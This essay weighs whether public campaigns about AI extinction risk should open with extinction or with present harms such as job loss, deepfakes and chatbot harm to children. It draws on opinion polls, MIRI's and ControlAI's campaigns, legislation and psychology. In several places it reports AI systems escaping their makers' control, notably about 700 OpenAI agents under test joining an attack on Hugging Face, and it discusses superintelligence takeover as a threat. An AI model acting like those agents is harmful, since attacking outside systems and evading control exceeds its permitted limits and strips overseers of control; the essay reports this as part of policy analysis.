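# Should warnings about AI extinction begin with present harms?

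## How the dispute arose and what the public already believes

Some people who build, study or campaign about artificial intelligence (AI) believe that a sufficiently advanced system could kill all or nearly all humans, a possibility usually called extinction risk. They worry mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially every mental task and that its makers may be unable to control. Many of them also think that governments will restrain the technology only if voters demand it, but they disagree about what to tell voters.

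Campaigners who use extinction-first messaging state the extinction risk from AI at once and make it the main reason for action. Others begin with present harms, meaning damage that AI is doing now or plainly soon will do, such as job loss, deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people) and chatbots that hurt children. This strategy is called gateway framing when the speaker hopes that the attention and trust it wins will later lead the audience to consider extinction risk. Some campaigners talk only about present harms, because they doubt the extinction argument or because they expect laws passed for other reasons to restrain the dangerous systems as well. Others discuss present harms and extinction risk in the same speech, usually by tracing both to companies racing to release systems that they do not fully control.

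At a first meeting, gateway framing, which starts with present harms and raises extinction later, sounds the same as a campaign on present harms alone. The two differ only once the gateway speaker brings up extinction with an audience that came to hear about something else. Evidence that people respond well to a message about jobs therefore supports both strategies equally, unless someone also measures whether those people go on to take extinction seriously.

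Success can also mean several things. A message might make people express more worry in polls. It might raise the salience of AI, meaning how highly people rank it among the most important problems. Or it might mobilise people to act on their concern, for example by signing a petition, writing to a legislator or protesting. A speech may also widen what campaigners call the Overton window, the range of ideas people can voice in politics without being dismissed as extreme, even if it persuades few of its listeners.

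### From quiet work to open warnings

For years, most people who took extinction risk seriously said little about it to the general public. Many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good, and they preferred to do technical research, work inside AI companies and advise officials privately. One reason was that an official may listen to a careful adviser but ignore a crowd. Another was that publicity might draw more money into AI, tie the cause to one political party or make a technical argument sound like a film plot, and any of these would be hard to undo. Critics in the same circles answered that quiet advisers depended on the goodwill of the companies whose products they feared, and that a politician who privately accepts the risk can do little about it until voters have heard the argument.

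Street protest sharpened the disagreement. When PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI systems, began to demonstrate, sympathetic sceptics feared that passers-by would be wary of an organised crowd with a strange cause, and that a hostile news story could easily link the protesters to vandals. They also said that a placard conveys much less than a leaflet about who supports the cause and why. Defenders replied that the purpose of protest is to widen the Overton window. They added that even a fringe reputation can help, because people who share the aim but dislike the method may join a more moderate organisation. Both sides relied far more on intuition and volunteers' experience than on data.

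The best-known break with reticence came in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center wanted to make the most severe worries easier to voice and to show experts how many of their colleagues shared them. The statement's brevity helped. It named no mechanism, date or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

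The statement's effect on the public is less clear. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper that argues for starting with present harms, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) judge the statement the most successful effort of its kind at capturing attention, but see little strong evidence that such warnings increased public interest in regulating AI. The yearly figures in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) only partly fit that judgment. The share of US adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The jump coincided with the statement, but also with the rise of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and the figures cannot separate their effects.

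Other organisations followed the Center in speaking publicly, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked mostly on technical problems. In September 2026, warnings from inside the industry reached people who had never looked for them. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother, Molly Kinder, who was walking home from her children's elementary school and stopped when she saw social media posts in which AI insiders warned of human extinction. Campaigners who open with jobs can no longer assume that their audience hasn't heard about extinction.

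### What the pollsters asked

Both camps start from opinion polls, and American figures on AI and extinction range from 16% to 73%. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys of general attitudes to AI and found that wording and answer options affected the results, although negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey.

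Five polls directly address extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the highest figure, and Yahoo/YouGov (2025) has the bluntest wording. YouGov (2025) tracks concern about the end of the human race, while YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares AI with other possible causes of extinction. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of registered voters for the magazine The Argument.

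| Poll | Date and sample | Question, in substance | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026; US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025; 1,770 US adults | How likely is it that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point in the future? | 53% likely (20% very, 34% somewhat, with rounding) |
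| YouGov | 27–30 June 2025; 1,112 US adult citizens | How concerned are you about AI causing the end of the human race? | 43% concerned (16% very, 27% somewhat) |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025; 1,128 US adult citizens | Which causes of human extinction are the most likely? (up to three) | 16% chose robots or AI, 55% nuclear war |

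The wording "could potentially threaten" is weak enough that a person who puts the chance of extinction at one in fifty can honestly answer "somewhat concerned". We also don't know what threat the 73% had in mind. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Some of the concerned majority may therefore have been thinking of a war or a terrorist attack rather than the runaway superintelligence that extinction-first speakers usually describe.

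The Yahoo/YouGov question sets a higher bar, since respondents had to call the destruction of humanity likely, and 53% did. But it gave them no "not sure" option, which the same survey offered on many other questions about AI. Some 61% also thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, so at least 14% must have endorsed both predictions. The two are compatible, since an AI less intelligent than humans could still start a nuclear war, but the overlap looks more like people agreeing with whatever prediction is in front of them. Only 47% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, fewer than thought it would probably destroy humanity. It would be rash to read the 53% as a settled belief held by half the country.

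Press reports from mid-September 2026 give similar majorities. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) puts the figure at 63%, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) puts it at about two-thirds. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) attributes a similar result to a Politico poll. The three articles appeared within three days and may well describe the same survey, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

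Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that concern about losing control of AI was holding steady at around 60% in various polls. YouGov had by then recorded a rise in concern about AI ending the human race, from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, but the margin of error was about four points, so the rise was barely distinguishable from noise. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* later reported a larger rise among liberals, from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%. In a poll of 18–21 September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

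Advocates of quiet work had feared this split, though the polls cannot show whether public advocacy caused it. The split may also be recent. In *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 about sixteen worries and found no link between political leaning and overall concern. The sample was small and recruited online, and the questions differed from those in the polls, so the comparison is only suggestive.

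When pollsters ask the same people about present harms and extinction, far more say they are concerned about present harms. In June 2025, 63% told YouGov they were very concerned about deepfakes, and 16% said the same about the end of the human race. A separate YouGov survey, about technology in general, found 84% concerned about misinformation, 79% about children's development and 41% about a technology ending the human race. Misinformation also came first on Travis M.'s list, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job loss. Worry about work has grown quickly. In March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

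People who scored high on one of the sixteen worries tended to score high on the rest (the average correlation was 0.48), and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers. This may encourage speakers who open with present harms, since someone who comes to a meeting about deepfakes is probably receptive to talk of superintelligence. Speakers who prefer to open with extinction can reply that such a person doesn't need to hear about present harms first. The correlation also doesn't show that making people more worried about one harm makes them more worried about another.

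### Why people can worry about AI and still rank it low

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit whose staff include two people who co-wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. The foundation's press release for its *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) stresses personal fears, such as the erosion of relationships. A second-hand account, The Digital Speaker's *60% Fear AI Love More Than Mass Unemployment*, says 60% were worried about relationships and 57% about jobs. If those figures are right, they are three points apart and do not support the headline's claim that 60% of people fear one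 more than the other.

Jain found the same gap in a single American sample, where 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction named AI as a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. These figures are rough because the published percentages are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to how voters ranked AI.

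Part of the explanation is how the questions are asked. Respondents can say they are very concerned about many issues when asked about each one separately, but when asked to choose their top two, they will usually pick rent and health care. Another part is how distant the danger seems. In a conversation about the poll, Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. The study by Travis M. fits this argument, since 55% of participants were highly concerned about what AI would do to society, but 35% were highly concerned about what it would do to them.

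The salience of AI also depends on the question asked. GZERO Media (2026) described a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. A question about the next five years favours problems that people expect to grow, whereas Jain's two places went to current issues. Low salience is well supported as a finding about present priorities, but most of the evidence predates the warnings of September 2026, and salience could change.

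The public already broadly agrees on policy. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Asked what American AI companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that the public wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

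Those who favour extinction-first messaging take all this to mean that the hard part of persuasion is largely done. In their view, most people already grant that AI might threaten human survival, but don't yet sense that the danger is near or that serious people want to act on it. Opening with deepfakes conveys neither point. They see Jain's quarter of the electorate as the natural audience because it accepts the premise but has not yet drawn the conclusion.

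Advocates of gateway framing think the extinction argument has reached the same quarter without moving them. They expect that more of it would produce more belief that people don't act on, partly because reminders of death put people on the defensive. Unemployment and mental health already stand above AI in the Seismic ranking, so a campaign that ties AI to them can draw on existing concern instead of having to create it. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue for haste on political grounds, because elites and institutions largely settle policy on issues the public does not rank highly, and the technology lobby is strong in the United States.

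Jain's figures offer limited support for the gateway reading, because they show that people can believe in the danger without making it a priority. But respondents only had to tick "likely", and they did so months before the September warnings. A voter who expected extinction within ten years might rank it very differently. Yank-Jacobs suspects that only a crisis will raise the salience of AI. Jain cites the precedent of abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it.

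## The case for stating extinction risk first

The fullest argument for extinction-first messaging comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is based on policy rather than polls. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI set out to persuade the major powers to halt development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide, because it believes that nothing less will prevent disaster. But legislators work by compromise, and MIRI fears that compromise will weaken most AI bills until they no longer protect anyone. It thinks legislators will pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understand the real reason for them, which is that a smarter-than-human system with the wrong goals would kill everyone, including their own children.

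This argument will not persuade someone who thinks that modest rules on testing and reporting would make AI much safer. They have less to fear from compromise and may well prefer whichever message gets those rules passed. So people disagree about what to tell voters partly because they disagree about which laws would help. MIRI does make one smaller request, which is that governments and AI companies prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical arrangements they would need to halt dangerous development if they later decided to.

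MIRI's communications manager wrote that several people had advised the institute to be more diplomatic, stay within the Overton window and avoid losing credibility by sounding weird. MIRI declined for three reasons. First, few people make the candid case in public, because many other organisations already take the diplomatic approach, even though many of their staff privately agree with MIRI. Second, audiences are numb to ordinary politics and know when someone is manipulating them. Third, and probably most important in MIRI's view, softened warnings cannot justify measures as drastic as a worldwide halt. MIRI accepted that people might discount it or stop inviting it in the short term, but expected to keep its reputation for plain speaking.

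The shortage of candid speakers gives some organisations a reason to be blunt, but that reason weakens as more of them become blunt. The point about manipulation applies to gateway framing, since people who came to a meeting about deepfakes may feel tricked when the speaker turns to extinction. MIRI offered no data on how often that happens, and admitted that it found the effect of its op-eds, podcasts and interviews hard to measure. It did have evidence that bluntness attracts attention. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote a very candid article for TIME in 2023. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing.

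### Mild requests and the California bill

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, took the argument further in MIRI's 2025 *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, arguing that a mild request can make the speaker look dishonest. If someone believes that AI will kill everybody and asks for an annual report, a listener may reasonably suspect that the speaker doesn't believe it, or that the report serves some other purpose. Soares also recalled a dinner with an elected official at which he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest warning any of them gave was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that he worried superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

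Soares's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised the drafters to be much more explicit that AI might cause extinction and that the state needed rules strong enough to prevent it. The first drafts had only weak enforcement powers, which the legislature soon removed. The bill passed, but the governor vetoed it.

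One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that Soares's advice had been completely wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a slightly weaker one might have become law. Soares drew the opposite conclusion from how politicians talked about regulating AI. Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would protect established companies from new competitors. Soares took such remarks to mean politicians saw the bill as interference in an ordinary young industry, perhaps for the benefit of its biggest firms, and did not understand that it was about extinction.

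The events do not settle the matter. Cruz and Vance had no vote in California, and a politician who thinks that light rules help China might oppose strong ones even more. But a single veto is weak evidence of whether the governor would have signed a weaker bill. Soares's advice combined two changes, a franker explanation and stronger rules, and the drafters could have made either without the other. He conceded that the episode did not show whether he or his friend was right. The friend was later surprised by how strong the endorsements for Soares's forthcoming book were, but pointed out that frankness could work in 2025 even if it would have failed in 2023.

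Soares also wants people to speak of the danger as obvious and serious, because listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief and treat it as shameful. This could easily backfire with people who don't find the threat obvious. For example, he suggests asking a dismissive listener what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't, and some listeners will hear that as a put-down. Soares acknowledges that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash, and says he is recommending courage in what people say, not in their tone.

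Still, confidence doesn't answer specific objections. A commenter at The Argument observed that many academics are much smarter than the people who run the country, yet their intelligence gives them almost no advantage. Someone who thinks this way needs an explanation of how a superintelligent system would turn better planning into power, and a speaker who treats the conclusion as obvious is likely to skip it.

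### PauseAI and ControlAI

One PauseAI organiser initially believed in gateway framing but changed his mind after about a year. He had reasoned that people who become vegan for the environment usually come round to the moral argument, and he expected people who wanted to pause AI for any reason to come round to extinction risk in the same way. Recruiting people with other concerns proved harder than he had thought. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material and got no response. A few media campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. He now thinks extinction should be at the front of everything PauseAI does, even when a protest is about something else. When PauseAI accused Google DeepMind of breaking safety commitments from an international summit in Seoul, it presented extinction as a major reason to care in its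 signs, its speeches and its comic sketch.

His experience tested only the first half of the gateway strategy. Hardly anyone joined over copyright, so he never learned whether such recruits would later take extinction seriously. He isn't sure why the artists ignored the appeal, and he didn't try an extinction message on the same group. Job loss or harm to children might also have drawn more people than copyright did. Even so, his account is a reason not to assume that people angry about a present harm will join a group whose real concern is something else.

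ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs legislators in several countries, has had more success with the direct approach. It tells them that superintelligence could cause human extinction and asks them to support its campaign publicly. In June 2026 it listed more than 100 supporters among British lawmakers and had briefed more than 300 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. By August, according to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, it had briefed more than 400 and had over 125 British and 30 Canadian supporters. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) says he led the Canadian work and that it had over 40 supporters by late November. He had personally briefed more than 135 of Canada's roughly 430 parliamentarians, for at least half an hour each.

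If most of the Canadian supporters came from those meetings, nearly three in ten of the legislators he met signed ControlAI's statement. That is strong evidence against the fear that politicians will shun anyone who mentions extinction, but weaker evidence about voters. A legislator who agrees to a meeting hears a long explanation and can ask questions, whereas most voters will see a headline or a short video. Signing a statement is also a much smaller commitment than voting for a law, and ControlAI did not brief a comparable group about present harms to see how many would sign.

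ControlAI had earlier campaigned against deepfakes, which complicates the example. If that work gave it contacts and a good reputation among legislators, its later success would be partly due to gateway framing. ControlAI attributes its success partly to the thousands of messages that constituents sent to their representatives, and there seems to be no public evidence on whether the deepfake campaign helped.

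Groups that lead with extinction also join campaigns that open with other concerns. ControlAI and PauseAI both signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside trade unions and religious organisations. The text, available in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, begins with machines replacing people, first as creators, caregivers and companions and then in most jobs. It then demands a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

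### A best-seller and its political aftermath

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that argues what its title states. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, and interviews with the two men drew millions of views, according to MIRI (2025). The economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon endorsed it. Some journalists called the book a must-read and others dismissed it.

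Endorsements are a selected sample, and Soares was fairly open about how he and Yudkowsky gathered them. Most of the famous people they wrote to without an introduction didn't answer. Most people working in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, although some officials praised the book privately. Almost everyone the pair reached through a distant acquaintance responded well, but Soares was relying on memory because the table they tried to log their attempts in had become disorganized.

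The most informative figure is for national security professionals, because Soares could say roughly how many he and Yudkowsky had approached. Of about seven, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The group is small and the two men chose whom to ask, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that serious people will not discuss the subject. Such endorsements may widen the Overton window, but they are poor evidence that the book persuaded ordinary readers, since publishers print praise and leave out refusals.

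At the end of 2025, MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact. But members of Congress had told MIRI that the book influenced their thinking, and MIRI found its conversations with policymakers more productive than a year earlier. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a critic asked which of MIRI's past projects had been major successes and how it could tell. At the time, MIRI still hoped to hire someone to measure which of its messages worked.

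Political activity increased sharply in September 2026. On the 8th the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain, and on the same day *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in both Britain and the United States. Three days later, in a letter published by ControlAI, more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked the prime minister to back Sobel's bill and seek an international agreement. The government rejected the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). In October the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake planned to call for restrictions on superintelligence in a Commons debate (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*).

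Resistbot's petition *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* urged US senators to co-sponsor Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. But President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing extinction, and House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against rushing to regulate, according to another petition, Care2's *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*.

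The book may have prepared some of these legislators, but the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, set off the wider alarm in Washington. He left because he feared that the leading companies were racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence, according to OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). After he went public, American lawmakers called for new rules, as BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported. In November a congresswoman was still asking how many more engineers and scientists at AI companies would have to warn the country before it regulated the industry (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, 2026). When MIRI announced that the global conversation on AI had begun, it pointed to Coxon's resignation, calls for a possible slowdown from company heads and over a thousand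 employees, and a series of incidents in which AI systems had gone rogue.

Coxon was about as blunt as Yudkowsky and Soares, so his success supports extinction-first messaging, at least from someone who has just quit a job at an AI company. It is hard to say how much the bluntness itself contributed. Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reported growing alarm among both Democrats and Republicans, but also noted that the warnings came after AI agents had gone rogue. Lawmakers therefore already had a visible danger to consider when they heard about extinction risk.

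### Whether extinction warnings sell AI

Extinction warnings from inside the AI industry can look like advertising. In July 2026 Anthropic released a commercial which, according to Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, hinted that AI could do so. When company leaders spoke out in September, Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* raised the question of what they had to gain. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that a warning can be sincere and still sell the product, because customers and investors will assume that a technology able to end civilisation can also do their office work. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering selling shares to the public at the time. Serazio also noted that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed a 2023 open letter asking for a pause in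 AI development.

Coxon had already denied that the fear was a marketing stunt, in a passage that Angus (2026) quoted in *THE ALARM BELLS ARE RINGING*. He said that many executives and senior researchers sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, the public hears less alarm than insiders feel. But that doesn't rebut Serazio, whose argument allows for sincere speakers. A better reply is that someone who demands a worldwide halt is asking governments to ban the product, which would destroy the sales that the warning supposedly promotes. MIRI sells no AI, and it spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it earned from it.

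A MIRI writer worried in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)* that readers would take even an engaging style as a sales pitch and look for hidden motives. Soares's advice to cite the heads of AI companies makes this suspicion more likely, because people have more reason to question those executives' motives than anyone else's. Academics and people who have left the industry are probably safer to cite.

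### MIRI's advertising campaign

In 2024 MIRI left protests and grassroots work to others. By August 2026 it was asking supporters to write to their representatives and to pledge to join a march in Washington that would happen only if 100,000 people pledged. In November it launched *Do not accept*, a campaign with a short film and a website that presents the development of AI as a list of terms and conditions that nobody agreed to.

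The first item on the list is that AI systems are already escaping their makers' control. MIRI illustrates it with an incident in which, during a test, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The claim that AI will very likely kill everyone comes fourth. So MIRI also opens with something that has already happened. But it chose an early example of the loss of control that it expects to be fatal, and visitors read about extinction on the same page. A campaigner who starts with copyright or job loss has to explain much more to get from there to extinction.

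In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026), a user of LessWrong, an online forum where people have discussed AI risk for many years, objected that the film asserts that superintelligence threatens everything we love without explaining why, and that neither the film nor the website defines superintelligence. Most viewers already agree that human extinction would be bad. They lack a link between superintelligence and extinction, and the film's emotional force doesn't supply one. rcc suggested that an advertisement announcing that scientists are trying to kill you would not send many people to a website for the details.

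The website partly answers this complaint. It explains that developers grow and train AI systems but cannot program their behaviour directly, and it cites sources throughout. However, under the claim that AI will very likely kill everyone, it begins with the one-sentence 2023 statement and a list of famous signatories, and explains the reasons for their concern only afterwards.

Two other forum users defended the film. Caleb Biddulph thought that many people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of murderous machines from *The Terminator*, and that many respond better when the emotional appeal comes before the arguments. Seth Herd said that any advertising was better than none, because having none suggests that few people really care. rcc agreed that an emotional appeal was a good idea but doubted that the public would make the connection, since most people's picture of AI comes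 from bad helpdesk chatbots. Even people who tell pollsters that AI is likely to end humanity may be unable to say how. MIRI could cheaply test how much the film leaves unexplained by showing it to strangers and then asking them why superintelligence might kill them.

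## The case for starting with present harms

Trippenbach and colleagues expect most people to refuse to dwell on how superintelligence might kill everyone, even if they understand it. They blame this on three common habits of mind.

### The psychological argument

People avoid reminders of death. Trippenbach and colleagues rely on terror management theory, which holds that such reminders make people anxious, and that they respond by clinging to what they already believe. A stark slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may therefore get people's attention but then lead them to dismiss the warning.

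People also underestimate exponential growth. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but even highly educated people who know about the bias tend to guess too low. This makes forecasts feel unrealistic when they involve AI systems helping to build better AI systems and progress that keeps speeding up. People also find it hard to engage with dangers that they can't relate to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and films such as *The Terminator* portray stopping one as a job for a superhero.

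Stories about particular victims make a danger seem more common, because people judge how common something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. Any parent can imagine losing a child. Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents allege that it coached him. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction warnings of 2023 and 2024, and rose only when the press reported suicides like his in late August 2025.

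Only the search figures in this argument are evidence about AI. The rest is general psychology, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that none of their experiments shows that these habits of mind affect people when they hear about AI. Searches also measure curiosity, which may fade before anyone writes to a legislator. Extinction was a weak theme in both the team's own message test and a later British trial, but neither result shows which habit of mind was the cause.

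The claim about death is the shakiest. In 2022 a large replication project, Many Labs 4, failed to reproduce one of the classic experiments behind terror management theory. Raine's story is also a dreadful reminder of death, yet Trippenbach and colleagues offer it as the kind of story that moves people most. If they are right, personal connection must explain most of the difference. But the experiments they cite on personal connection mainly showed that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, not that they act on it. Misjudging exponential growth would make people think that mass unemployment, as well as superintelligence, is far off.

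Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest whom to approach first. They sorted their survey respondents into twenty groups and picked out those who worried about AI and tended to take part in politics. One group, the World Guardians, is fairly affluent and socially progressive, signs petitions and already worries about climate change. Its members are used to caring about distant dangers, so they might be among the easiest people to reach with an extinction message too.

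### Nuclear and climate campaigns

Nuclear war is a difficult case for this psychology. *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film, showed viewers the destruction of their own country, and Trippenbach and colleagues list it among the films that moved the public. They explain in a footnote that nuclear war was not remote from people's experience then, because every schoolchild had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions of people remembered the bombed cities of Europe and Asia. The campaigners of the 1950s and 1960s, whose work led to international treaties, remembered the Second World War themselves.

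This is plausible, but it implies that people will face the prospect of mass death once they can picture it. Few of the film's American viewers had ever seen a bombed city, so most must have pictured one from photographs and newsreels. If second-hand images were enough in 1983, news of AI agents breaking into Hugging Face might have a similar effect now. That would support pairing extinction with the example of a rogue AI, as MIRI's *Do not accept* campaign does, at least as much as opening with jobs.

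The climate movement is the other usual comparison. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published in Waging Nonviolence and written by a member of Social Change Lab, which studies how protest movements grow, names five things a movement needs: shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a story to tell, resources and a political opening. AI had produced grievances, but they were scattered. Hollywood writers struck over AI scripts, and Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after facial recognition misidentified him. Geoffrey Hinton's warning about the end of humanity soon dropped out of the news. The article advises linking the strikes and the wrongful arrests to the insiders' warnings, much as climate campaigners turned many local concerns into one cause.

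But the climate successes it describes are Greta Thunberg's school strike and Extinction Rebellion's 2019 protests, which both used the language of catastrophe. They came after scientists had spent decades explaining the problem, so they may only show that alarming messages work on a public that already knows the subject.

### Whether narrow laws widen

Public anger about chatbots can help prevent extinction only if it leads to laws that restrain the most dangerous AI systems, and Trippenbach and colleagues think it could. Air quality, biodiversity and energy security were once separate concerns that gradually became a single political cause, "the environment". Worries about children, work and misinformation might combine in the same way, until politicians face pressure from so many groups that they have to act. A law prompted by suicides linked to chatbots could require safety tests before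 release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same tools to address catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that none of this is automatic, and that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots.

In 2026, supporters of gateway framing cited a British precedent. Molly Russell was 14 when she died in 2017, and her father publicly blamed harmful material Instagram had recommended to her. In 2022 a coroner found that "the negative effects of online content" had contributed to her death. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act a year later. The Act covers far more than material about self-harm, and ministers have kept extending it. They moved to bring AI chatbots under it after people used Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexual images of real people. The Act survived a repeal petition signed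 by more than half a million people, supposedly because every party supports child safety.

This story simplifies the history. The government had published a plan for internet safety in October 2017, a month before Molly died, and its bill was already in Parliament when the coroner reported. Her case surely strengthened the law, but it did not start it. Ministers also narrowed the bill before it passed by dropping the duties on material that is legal but harmful to adults. Every extension since has concerned the same subject, the effects of online services on their users.

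A company could build a superintelligence without releasing it. The attack on Hugging Face came from agents that OpenAI was still testing. To prevent danger from unreleased systems, a government would have to inspect systems during development, decide which ones nobody may build, and get other countries to agree. A regulator that already tested chatbots would have some of the necessary staff and legal powers. But persuading legislators to give it the new task would still require the extinction argument.

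California offers a closer test because in 2025 it passed one law on companion chatbots and another, SB 53, on the developers of the most advanced models. SB 53 makes these companies publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. It grew out of SB 1047 rather than the chatbot law. SB 1047, a stricter, vetoed bill that Soares had wanted to make blunter, was about catastrophe from the start.

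Some narrow laws do come to cover much more than they first did. Congress wrote the Clean Air Act of 1970 mainly to deal with smog and soot, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that it also covered greenhouse gases. That change took 37 years, and many people who fear superintelligence expect it to arrive much sooner than that.

### Campaigners who take side roads

John Sherman worked in television and video until he read Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME. He now runs GuardRail Now, a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the general public. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he says that extinction is his primary concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". In a clear example of gateway framing, he wants campaigners to seek out people who worry about their children or about data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that AI depends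 on.

Alex McCoy has a different reason for talking about the same harms. He leads work with the political left at Humans First, an advocacy group, and he expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these the symptoms, and he thinks the disease is a small set of billionaires who answer to nobody and are gathering enormous power. Because he blames the same people for both, McCoy can move from jobs to superintelligence without changing the subject, which is harder for Sherman.

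Data centres show how strongly a local grievance can move people. In Festus, Missouri, hundreds of residents packed a school gymnasium to question a $6 billion project, according to *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (Hawley, 2026). The council approved it anyway, and a few weeks later voters removed every incumbent up for re-election. By contrast, PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. The comparison is a little unfair, because Festus residents could vote out the people who made the decision, and voters have no similar power over superintelligence.

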